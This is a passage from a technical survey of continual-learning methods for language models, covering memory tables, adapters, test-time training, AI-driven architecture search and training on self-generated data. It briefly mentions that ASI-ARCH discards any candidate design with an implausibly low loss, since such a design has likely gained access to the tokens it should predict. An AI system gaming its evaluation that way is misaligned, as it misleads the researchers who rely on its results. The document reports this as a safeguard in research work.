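N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that read the slot. Suppose one slot receives 0.5% of the reads for a new fact, but all 1,000 ordinary batches also read it. Its score is 0.005 × ln(1,001 / 1,001) = 0. Another slot receives 0.05% of the reads for the fact, but only nine ordinary batches read it, so it scores 0.0005 × ln(1,001 / 10), or about 0.0023. Training changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, which are 0.05% of the table.

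The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for a LoRA adapter and 89% for full fine-tuning, and it learned at least as many of the new facts as either.

These tables only partly meet the definition of a module. The old values of changed slots can be saved and restored, but two facts may share a slot, so undoing one may also undo the other. Lin and colleagues also built the table into the model before pre-training, so removing it would break the model. Adding a table to a finished model is harder. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced some feed-forward layers of a small Qwen model with tables. This immediately damaged the model, so they trained the tables on general conversations to repair it.

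*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared replacing the layers with adding tables beside them. They trained the same Qwen model, with about 500 million weights, on medical exam questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical exam (new task) | Trivia (old knowledge) | Perplexity |
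|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Tables replace three layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Tables beside three layers | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA adapter | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Adding tables beside the existing layers caused almost no forgetting, but the model learned only about half as much as with LoRA and became 10.5% larger. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal gains on the new task, so stopping LoRA earlier might also have reduced forgetting. This makes their result weaker than that of Lin and colleagues, whose model had learned to use its table throughout pre-training.

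### Memories of the model's own reasoning

Cartridges and generated adapters need a text to learn from. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi, 2026) instead makes modules from a model's attempts at mathematics problems, without an answer key. Each module is a soft prompt, 20 trained vectors that go in front of the question as if they were words. It has about 80,000 numbers, 0.001% as many as the model.

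Training a memory takes ten steps. At each step, the model makes eight new attempts at the problem it has just answered. Attempts that match the most common answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and GRPO uses these rewards to adjust the soft prompt. When a new problem arrives, software retrieves the memory most similar to it, and the model answers once with the memory and once without. If the answers differ, a separate verifier model picks one.

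On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 51.4% for a Llama model and from 67.0% to 72.5% for a Qwen model. Retrieving a written solution to a similar problem raised the Llama model's accuracy only to 46.3%. Part of the gain comes from a second attempt and a verifier, which also help without the memories. Dorovatas and colleagues measured this on two smaller sets of problems. The ranges in the table cover two ways of retrieving memories.

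| | Llama, AMC23 | Llama, AIME24 | Qwen, AMC23 | Qwen, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 3.3% | 50% | 10% |
| Two attempts and a verifier | 25% | 4.2% | 57% | 16% |
| Memories and a verifier | 23–26% | 7–8% | 56–63% | 12–13% |

In two of the four columns, the memories added little or nothing beyond the second attempt. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to about one problem. The larger gains on MATH500 are more convincing, but the team reports no such comparison for them.

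An organisation may also want a memory to leave things out. *Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) trains a model to follow written instructions about what to store in its memory. A clinic could use recorded calls to teach the model when nurses refer patients to a doctor, but tell it to ignore the outdated medical advice in the same calls.

### Harm while a module is attached

Doc-to-LoRA provides the clearest evidence that an adapter can harm a model's performance even when the base model is protected. Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the model unrelated reading-comprehension questions without their passages. With the adapter, the model scored 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.201 for the original model with the same sentence in its context. An adapter generated from a book chapter also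 lowered the score, from 0.175 to 0.126. Adapters trained by ordinary context distillation did not cause this damage.

The team suspects that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because its training data contained only such questions. Adding unrelated questions to the training might help, but they have not tested this. Detaching the adapter removes the harm completely, which is an advantage over damaged weights, but this only helps if the software can detect when to detach it.

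### Choosing a module

Soft prompts for mathematics pose the same difficulty. Dorovatas and colleagues found that, with the five best memories for AMC23, about a fifth of the answers whose correctness changed went from right to wrong, and different memories helped with different problems. In a separate experiment on MATH500, always choosing correctly between the Llama model's answers with and without a memory would have raised accuracy from 45.0% to 55.4%.

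Choosing memories by similarity brought no improvement when the team stored them as LoRA adapters instead of soft prompts. In the Qwen model's run on AMC23, three adapters accounted for about 72% of retrievals. In earlier tests of each adapter alone, the one retrieved most often had made no difference, another had improved a single answer, and the third had made the model worse. Soft prompts worked better, probably because they start as a copy of the question's vectors and so remain easy to compare with new questions.

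A verifier catches some of these mistakes, but the one in this experiment was a 7-billion-weight model trained to judge mathematical reasoning, and few kinds of office work have a comparable verifier. *MoEGen* (2026) reduces the storage needed for a large library by keeping only a short code for each expert and having a shared hypernetwork turn the chosen codes into an adapter. The result still depends on how well the router chooses the codes.

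### Combining modules

Some questions need two modules at once, such as one for a company's database and one for its reporting rules. Attaching two LoRA adapters adds their effects, but each adapter was trained without the other. If both learned to raise the score of the same token by 2, together they raise it by 4. Averaging the adapters avoids this overshoot but weakens what each one does. In the Mistral comparison, the averaged adapter scored 66.1%, while a single adapter trained on all the tasks together scored 71.9%. However, joint training requires all the data in one place, which separate modules are often meant to avoid.

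Cartridges are easier to combine, because the software can place one after the other. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained Cartridges on the annual reports of four companies and joined them in pairs without further training. On questions that needed both reports, the model predicted the reference answers better with two Cartridges than with one. It also did better than when it read the reports as text, but the text version was missing part of the material because two reports of about 100,000 tokens each did not fit into the model's 128,000-token context.

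Doc-to-LoRA joins the adapters for successive chunks of a document so that their effects add up. The hypernetwork trained on at most eight chunks, yet the model could recall a number hidden in a document of 40 chunks almost every time. This shows that 39 irrelevant adapters did not cancel the effect of a useful one. The test provides little evidence about whether the model can combine facts from several chunks, because the number was in only one of them.

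### When the base model is replaced

A module fits only the model it was trained with. If an adapter's matrix A takes 4,096 numbers and the new model's layer supplies 5,120, the multiplication is impossible. *Heirloom* (2026) describes this problem for phones that train a personal adapter, with 17.4 million weights taking up 35 megabytes, on their owner's history. The old adapter can't be attached to the new base model, which has fewer layers, most of them using a different kind of attention with other matrices, and which numbers its tokens differently.

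An adapter may also fail on an updated model that has the same shape as the old one. Suppose the old model gives a score of 1 where 3 would be right, so the adapter learns to add 2. If an update raises the model's score to 2.5, the adapter pushes it to 4.5, which is further from 3 than the score without the adapter. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested old adapters on updated versions of Llama 3.1 and found that how well they worked depended on how the base model had changed.

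The most reliable remedy is to train every module again on the new model, which costs time and requires the original data. With Cartridges, an organisation with 300 documents would need about 150 hours on an eight-chip machine, at half an hour each. For adapters, researchers have proposed several ways to reuse the old ones:

- The old model, with its adapter attached, can act as a teacher for a new adapter. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a method called Trans-LoRA that does this with synthetic examples, generated from a few real ones. *Heirloom* also learns from the old personal model, so the phone need not keep the labelled history.
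- Software can convert the adapter directly by matching the main directions in the old and new weight matrices. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this without data or further training.
- Engineers can use the old adapter as a starting point and continue training it on the new model, as *GRAFT* does. This still requires data for the new task.
- *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) changes the original training so that adapters will keep working after the base model is updated.

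Judging such results requires knowing how much the two models differ. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) moved adapters between two checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small language model, in its text experiments. The checkpoints have the same layers and vocabulary, so the move was far easier than the phone upgrade in *Heirloom*.

An organisation that generates its adapters from documents can instead keep the documents and discard the adapters when the base model changes. Someone has to train a new hypernetwork for each base model, as Charakorn and colleagues did for Mistral and Qwen models, but the hypernetwork can then regenerate the whole library in seconds or minutes. An organisation that trained its adapters on logs and then deleted the logs for privacy reasons can't regenerate its adapters. They are its only record of what was learned from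 the logs, so the safest course is to keep the old base model running until a new module has learned from it. A customer that rents the model can do this only while the developer keeps the old version available.

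## Changing the architecture

A network's architecture is the number and width of its layers, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Changing it can mean three things. Engineers can grow a trained network to make room for new material, which is then stored in the added weights. They can build a network in which some weights keep changing while it reads, though these changes are usually temporary. Or AI systems can use the results of past experiments to design a new network. The experience is then reflected in the new network's design, but the network has to be trained from the beginning.

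### Growing a trained network

Suppose a neuron outputs 2 for some input, and an outgoing weight of 0.6 passes 1.2 on to the next layer. Engineers can copy the neuron with all its incoming weights, so that the copy also outputs 2, and give each of the two an outgoing weight of 0.3. The next layer receives 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2, as before. The network has an extra neuron but still gives the same answer to every input, so researchers call this function-preserving growth. Engineers can also add a whole layer without changing any answers, by multiplying its contribution by a gate that starts at zero:

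output = x + gate × new layer(x)

Some models contain many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Adding experts makes these models larger, though the router then has to learn when to use the new ones.

Net2Net, from 2015, started a larger network from a smaller trained one, initially preserving the function the smaller network had learned. Progressive networks, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, froze the old network and added a new one beside it for each task, with connections that let the new network use the old one's features. This preserved performance on old tasks, but the model grew with every task, and using it required knowing which task an input belonged to.

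In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) split neurons in the feed-forward layers of Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about 1 billion weights, and then trained only the copies. They taught separate models translation, science questions, mathematics problems and entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another). They measured forgetting with WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. The grown models learned the new tasks about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, and their WinoGrande accuracy barely changed. Full fine-tuning on translation or entailment drove WinoGrande accuracy almost to zero. Growing every layer meant training about 60% as many weights as the original model had. Growing only the nine or ten layers that mattered most for a task halved the number of trained weights and worked as well.

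The contrast probably overstates the benefit. Guessing would score about 50% on WinoGrande, so a score near zero suggests the fine-tuned models had stopped answering in the expected form and may still have had the knowledge. The team also used a learning rate of 0.001 throughout, which is high for full fine-tuning, and taught each model only one task.

Function-preserving growth guarantees the old answers only until training begins. If training moves the copy's outgoing weight from 0.3 to −0.1, the two neurons together pass on 0.4 instead of the old network's 1.2, for old inputs as well as new ones. Because the original neuron stays frozen, engineers can still recover the old model by deleting the copies and doubling the originals' outgoing weights, much as they could by removing a learned module.

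For mathematics, Adila and colleagues got better results by training all the incoming weights, old and new, and freezing the outgoing ones. But under the paper's equations, both copies of a neuron then start with the same weights and receive the same gradient, so they would stay identical unless something like random noise separated them. If they did stay identical, the added neurons would contribute nothing, and the gain would come from ordinary training of the original incoming weights. This variant also lost some of its old ability as the team expanded more layers.

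Adding capacity does not by itself prevent forgetting. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) grew a model from 12 layers to 48, giving it 857 million weights, and trained it on Wikipedia text, books and code in turn. In one training setup, its perplexity on the Wikipedia text rose from 25.9 to 127, although the added capacity persisted and the model went on learning. Forgetting also depends on how the model grows. *SCALE* (2025), from Samsung SDS, widens the existing layers and freezes all the original weights. On invented biographies, this avoided much of the severe forgetting that came with adding layers, and a model that learned Korean this way lost less of its English.

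Developers also grow models to save computation rather than to absorb new experience, by starting a large model from a smaller trained one. They can do this by stacking copies of the smaller model's layers. Stacking changes the model's answers, but further training repairs the damage. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports diminishing returns when the smaller model has already had very long training. If that holds generally, developers who keep growing the same model can't expect each round to help as much as the last.

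Growing a model meets the durability part of the absorption test, since the new weights remain after the context is cleared. But growth only adds capacity, and engineers still have to train the model to use it, with the example answers, rewards or teacher described in earlier sections.

### A memory that changes with every token

A language model uses attention to look up earlier text. Attention compares each new token with all the previous ones, so each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) limits attention to nearby text and adds a small neural network that serves as a memory of all earlier text. This network's weights change as the model processes text.

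For each token, the model computes a key and a value. The memory network should return the value when it receives the key, and its error is the squared distance between what it returns and the value. It then changes in two steps:

update = η × previous update − θ × slope of the error

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + update

A large slope means the token was surprising, so the memory changes more. The η term carries some of that surprise to the following tokens, because the text after a surprising event often matters too. The α term makes old content fade. The model recomputes η, θ and α for each token, using weights learned during normal training.

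Suppose the memory is a single weight of 1, the key is 1 and the value is 3. The memory returns 1, so the slope of the error is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and a previous update of 0.4, the new update is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.2. With α = 0.1, the memory becomes 0.9 × 1 + 1.2 = 2.1, so it now returns 2.1 for the same key, which is closer to 3.

The Titans models ranged from 170 million to 760 million weights. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a standard transformer, which is built on attention. On the hardest of three tests that hide a piece of information in 16,000 tokens of text, one version found it 95.2% of the time, while three earlier designs with compressed memories never did. Removing fading lowered a long-context score from 92.7% to 85.6%.

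In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design from the original paper's description because the code was not available. The memory helped in their version too. On a test of predicting which film a user would watch next, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.43, though a standard model still did slightly better. They then froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy at filling in missing words had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training made it worse. They suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. The result is a reason for caution about adapting one part alone, but the models were small and read short chunks of text, so it may not apply to Titans in general.

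### Ordinary training while the model reads

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, TTT-E2E, without a separate memory network. The model attends to the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, software takes one step of ordinary next-token training, using the average gradient over those tokens. This step updates some of the feed-forward weights, only in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that never changes, to protect what the model learned in pre-training.

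The starting weights need to be trained to predict well while being updated, whereas ordinary pre-training optimizes them to predict well as they are. Tandon and colleagues do this by running the updates on each practice document during training, measuring the prediction error along the way, and adjusting the starting weights to lower it. In a small experiment without attention, updating a normally trained network helped only slightly, but with this preparation the network predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

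With 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted the next token slightly better than full attention, by the same margin at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and it read the longest texts 2.7 times faster. Not all of the prediction advantage comes from what it learned while reading, because TTT-E2E was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Its benefit is clearest against a model with the same limited attention but no updates, which fell further behind as texts grew longer.

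It did not retain details. The table shows how often three of the 3-billion-weight models found an item hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens.

| | Passkey | Number | Long random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99% | 86% | 64% |
| Attention to 8,000 tokens, no updates | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| TTT-E2E | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The updates made no useful difference here. They compress the text, keeping its general patterns and discarding details that seem irrelevant. A coding assistant built this way might pick up a company's programming style from a long session but lose the exact name of the database it has to start. Preparing the starting weights also makes training slow. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training, it took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

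Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapted the idea to models that already exist. In each chosen feed-forward block, software updates only the final matrix, after every chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens:

new matrix = old matrix + learning rate × (targets)ᵀ × (activations)

The activations are the block's internal state at each token, and the targets come from the tokens that follow. The update therefore makes the block more likely to favour "database" when the state that preceded "database" recurs. The team proves, under simplifying assumptions, that using later tokens as targets raises the correct token's score, while the more common choice of the current token barely affects it.

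They gave a Qwen model with 4 billion weights about 35 billion tokens of further training, either with this mechanism or without it. On a long-context benchmark, the mechanism raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but slightly lowered it at 4,000. Models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights gained 2 to 3 points at 64,000 tokens. With 14 billion weights, the gain shrank to 1.2 points when the team also used a standard technique for extending a model's context. These gains are modest, but the models are larger than any used with the other designs here. Later work changes what the model writes into its weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the model's own internal state at the next token as the target, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates selective.

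### Parts that change at different speeds

In an ordinary transformer, attention takes in new information at every token, while the feed-forward layers never change after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) adds intermediate update rates by using a chain of feed-forward blocks, each with its own update interval. At each update, a block takes one gradient step based on all the tokens since its previous update.

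Suppose three blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. Over 16,384 tokens, the fastest block updates 32 times, the middle one 8 times and the slowest once. The fastest block adapts quickly and may soon overwrite what it has learned, but a slower block can still hold some of it. In some versions, the slower blocks also influence the starting weights of the faster ones, so the faster blocks can regain knowledge they have lost.

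The team's Hope model combines this chain with a version of the Titans memory that also learns how to produce its own keys and values. With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. In a separate comparison, removing the chain lowered Hope's score by 0.8 points, so other parts of the design produced much of the gain. Hope was worse than a transformer at finding several kinds of detail. On a test with many similar entries in 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 14.8% and the transformer scored 61.4%.

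The experiment closest to learning on the job used two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang. The team converted Llama 3 models to the multi-speed design with 15 billion tokens of further training. When the models learned only one language, the converted versions translated about as well as, or better than, a model that had the material in its context. When the models learned both languages one after the other, the ordinary model's translations became much worse. The version with three extra speeds did almost as well as the ordinary model had done with a single language.

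### After the session ends

All these designs change weights in response to experience, but they pass the absorption test only if the changes outlast the session.

| Design | What changes during reading | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | A small memory network | The knowledge goes when the context goes |
| TTT-E2E | Feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network | Each new document begins from the same starting weights |
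| In-Place TTT | The final matrix of chosen feed-forward blocks | Software restores the pre-trained matrix |
| Hope | Feed-forward blocks with different update intervals | Depends on the version; one resets blocks when their context ends |

Titans, TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT therefore don't meet the durability requirement as their designers use them. *Nested Learning* classifies test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns is lost once the context is removed. Hope comes closer, since its slow blocks could in principle carry knowledge from one session to the next. But the language and long-document experiments tested the model within one continuous stream, so they don't show how much it would retain in a new session.

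The reset isn't mathematically necessary. Software could save the changed weights and load them later. Tandon and colleagues describe a robotics study that gives some reason to try this, because its controller improved much more when the researchers never reset it. For language models, though, saving the weights would raise three difficulties.

Training prepares the starting weights of TTT-E2E for a limited number of updates. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 128 updates, but a month of work would take many thousands, far outside that range. Forgetting would then become as serious as in any other long run of updates. Titans has a related limit because its memory fades by design. If α stayed at 0.001, the memory would keep 37% of an association after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The model can set α close to zero to slow this fading, but it learned when to do so from documents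 rather than from months of work.

Storage is another difficulty. In a TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights, the part that changes contains 88 million numbers, or about 176 megabytes at two bytes each. A provider would have to store that much for every user, and far more with a larger model. If users shared the changed weights instead, one person's text could be exposed to another. Even with separate copies, the product would be harder to predict. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's publication IBM Think that users trust current models partly because their weights stay the same. He also said that Google's results with Hope had not solved forgetting.

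### Using past experiments to design the next network

People still choose most architectures, guided by published results and their own failed attempts. Several research groups have now handed this work to AI systems. The experience here is the record of which designs worked and which did not, and it changes the design of a later network instead of the weights of an existing one.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that designs neural networks in a repeating cycle. One AI agent reads summaries of earlier experiments and of about 100 research papers, proposes a design and writes the code. Another trains a small network with that design and fixes errors. A third compares the result with those of similar designs, works out what probably made the difference, and adds its analysis to the record for the next round.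 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, uses a similar cycle of proposals and automatic tests to improve many kinds of computer programs.

ASI-ARCH searched for better forms of linear attention, which takes less computation than ordinary attention and compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. It started from an existing design called DeltaNet. The system scored each candidate on its training loss, its benchmark results and a language model's assessment of the design. It also discarded any network whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because this usually means the network has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. The rule is a sensible guard against cheating, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

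The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet. The team trained about 150 of these again with 340 million weights, and 105 of them outperformed the existing designs in the comparison. The team then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The table shows average accuracy at that size on two groups of tests. The search had used only the first group to choose designs.

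| Design | Tests used in the search | New tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.8% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| Mamba2, designed by people | 56.5% | 44.6% | 51.4% |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.3% | 45.0% | 52.0% |
| HierGateNet | 56.6% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.4% | 45.2% | 51.6% |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.6% | 44.6% | 51.5% |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.7% | 44.9% | 51.1% |

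All five designs still outperformed DeltaNet overall, so the gains carried over to a network 65 times larger than those in the search. But the gains were small, and the best design's lead fell from 1.5 points on the tests used in the search to about 0.25 on the new ones. Part of the improvement probably came from fitting the designs to particular tests. The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 42% more memory. All the networks trained on the same number of tokens, so the gap would have been smaller if they had trained for the same time.

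A language model traced the ideas in each design to their apparent source. It attributed 38.2% of the ideas across all designs to past experiments, but 44.8% in the best 105. It attributed about half in both groups to human research papers, and the rest seemed original. The higher share in the best designs suggests that the record of past experiments helped, but this is only a correlation and relies on a model's guesses about where ideas came from. The lessons also worked in other networks, which is stronger evidence. The system condensed the 105 designs into general rules and applied them to three other kinds of network with 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points in the one most similar to DeltaNet and by 0.35 and 0.14 points in the other two.

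*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) tested the value of experience more directly. Its AI researchers shared their results, and in some runs each also kept a private history of its own work. Those with private histories were better at refining earlier ideas than those with only the shared results. The best design was found using models with 150 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, it beat a more recent relative of DeltaNet in every category of test. When the system judged designs only by how well they predicted text, their improvements carried over less reliably to other tests. This fits the narrower gains that ASI-ARCH's designs showed on new tests.

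An earlier system, Genesys, produced 1,162 designs and tested the more promising ones at sizes increasing from 14 million to 350 million weights. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) reports that its best designs beat well-known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks. None of these three projects trained a model with more than 1.3 billion weights, and Cursor's Composer 2 has more than 700 times as many. A one-point advantage in a small network may grow, shrink or disappear at that scale, and finding out would require an expensive training run.

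A new architecture can outlast any session and benefit every later model that uses it. But a model built with it starts with random weights and none of its predecessor's knowledge. Developers can use the record of experiments to build networks that learn faster or remember more, but the model still has to learn through training the lesson about starting the database. An AI system that also chose the data and ran that training could pass on both kinds of experience, which is the aim of automated post-training.

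## Training on data the model generates itself

All the methods so far that produce lasting changes end in training, but a log of a day's work is poor training data. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel points out that a model trained to predict every token of a session learns to recall the transcript, but doing the job better depends on a few insights from it. A coding assistant's log may mention the database once among thousands of lines of command output, and ordinary next-token training treats those words like all the others.

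Before training on the log, a model can turn it into better training material. It can restate the lesson in several wordings, write questions and answers about it, or work out what follows from it, such as that a connection error during testing probably means nobody started the database. It can also invent a practice task in which the database is off. The twenty-fact experiment described earlier showed how much varied examples can help.

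### Learning to write useful training text

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, which trains a model to write text that it can learn from. In the paper's experiment on factual knowledge, each round of this training had four steps.

1. The model read a passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and wrote a "self-edit", in this case a list of implications of the passage.
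2. Software fine-tuned a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit, using a LoRA adapter.
3. The copy answered questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy became the self-edit's score.
4. After trying five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the software kept the best one for each passage and fine-tuned the original model to write self-edits like these.

This training teaches the original model to write self-edits, and uses the copies that learned the passages only to score the self-edits. The team tried GRPO and another standard reinforcement learning method, but training was unstable, so they chose this simpler method of keeping the best examples.

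The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-7B answers questions about new passages when the passages are not in its context. The model learned the passages either one at a time, starting from the same weights each time, or 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
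| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's implications, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. After two rounds of SEAL training, the model's own text worked better as training data than text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But the wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the SEAL training. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model, before SEAL training, to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing its implications, accuracy on single passages reached 49.4%, higher than the 47.0% SEAL reached with the implications prompt. Two rounds of SEAL training with the rewriting prompt raised accuracy to 55.6%. Across five such prompts, SEAL training added between 2.5 and 11.4 points. GPT-4.1 received only the implications prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller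 model writes better training text in general.

SEAL takes a lot of compute because scoring each self-edit means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. With each test repeated three times, one round needed 750 fine-tuning runs and took about six hours on two H100 chips. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for each training passage, and a workplace log doesn't include them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

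The SEAL team also tested the method on ARC, visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. The model's self-edits specified training settings, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated or flipped copies of the examples. A Llama model with 1 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles from its context alone. Its self-edits led to a correct answer in 20% of trials before SEAL training and 72.5% after it. The 72.5% result comes from only 40 trials (29 successes) on eight puzzles, which the team had chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

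SEAL's reward covers only the current passage, so it does not discourage forgetting. As the model trained on a short series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

### A penalty for forgetting

*Self-Consolidating Language Models*, from May 2026, measured this problem over a longer series of updates. The team updated a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 100 passages, one after another. Before the updates, the model answered 28.2% of the questions about the passages. After 100 updates with SEAL's procedure, it answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages.

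The team's own method, SCoL, adds a penalty to the reward:

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop in accuracy on earlier passages

Suppose λ is 1. An update that scores 60% on the new passage but lowers earlier scores by 10 points on average earns 0.50. A gentler update that scores 55% without lowering earlier scores earns 0.55, so training favours it.

In this experiment, a separate SEAL-trained model had already written the implications. The model being updated chose only which of its 28 layers to change, up to ten. During training, software tried ten choices for each passage and kept the update with the highest reward. Later choices therefore came from a model that earlier updates had changed, as they would in a deployed product.

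| Method | Just after each update | Earlier passages, after all 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The penalty clearly reduced forgetting, but always updating only the last ten layers preserved almost as much, so most of the protection may come from leaving the earlier layers unchanged. Even with SCoL, the model answered fewer questions about the passages than before it trained on any of them.

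A second experiment used no questions during training. The model trained on the raw text of long documents, one segment at a time. The training rewarded an update for making the new text more predictable and penalised it for making earlier text less predictable. On 40 documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the trained model answered 42.3% of questions correctly without the document, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the document in its context. With so few documents, the difference could be due to chance, but the result suggests this kind of training doesn't always need labelled questions or rewritten text.

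### News from an invented future

It is hard to test whether a model has learned new facts. Real news soon enters the training data of newer models, and deliberately false facts, such as that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, conflict with much else a model has learned. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore invented plausible events for 2030 to 2035, including elections, tournaments and typhoons, and checked by hand that they were consistent.

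The team, based mainly at Georgia Tech, used these events to test a training method called Synapse. GPT-4.1 wrote the training text, so the model was not learning from data it had generated itself. The model first trained on invented news articles. It then trained on pairs of answers to the same question, which made the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Each worse answer gave outdated information, made something up or refused needlessly. When the invented facts were not enough to answer a question, the better answer was to decline. Half of the pairs came from a general dataset, to protect the model's other abilities.

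After learning 542 facts with Synapse, a Llama model with 8 billion weights answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, compared with about 63% for methods that put facts in the context. The Synapse model did much better on questions about an event's consequences, partly because the models with facts in their context declined to answer 44% of them. The in-context methods were better at recalling single facts, especially exact numbers such as a typhoon's wind speed. Giving the Synapse model ten retrieved facts as well removed this weakness.

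The training method contributed to the gain, since simpler fine-tuning on the same questions and preferred answers reached only about 12%. The Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 44.5% to 43.8% with the general pairs and to 40.4% without them. Zheng and colleagues added all the facts in one batch and did not test whether the model retains them after later updates, which is where SEAL did worst.

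### Inventing problems to practise on

Self-play generates training data without a source passage or set of facts. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who had won. In self-play for language models, the model invents problems and learns by solving them.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used small Python programs as the problems. The model wrote a program and an input, and Python ran the program to find the output. The model then had to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python checked the answers. For inventing a problem, the model earned:

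reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the model always or never solves it

A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, and one it solves in six scores 0.25, so the scoring favours problems that are hard but solvable.

The team supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Self-play raised the average score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights from 40.2% to 50.4% on tests of programming and mathematics. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had trained only on programs. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight version and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-weight one. Some of the improvement probably came from abilities the models already had, since ordinary instruction training had raised a closely related model from 39.8% to 46.7%.

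Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the Python checker. They trained two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counted as correct. The Challenger earned the most when half of the answers agreed:

reward = 1 − 2 × |share of answers that agree − 0.5|

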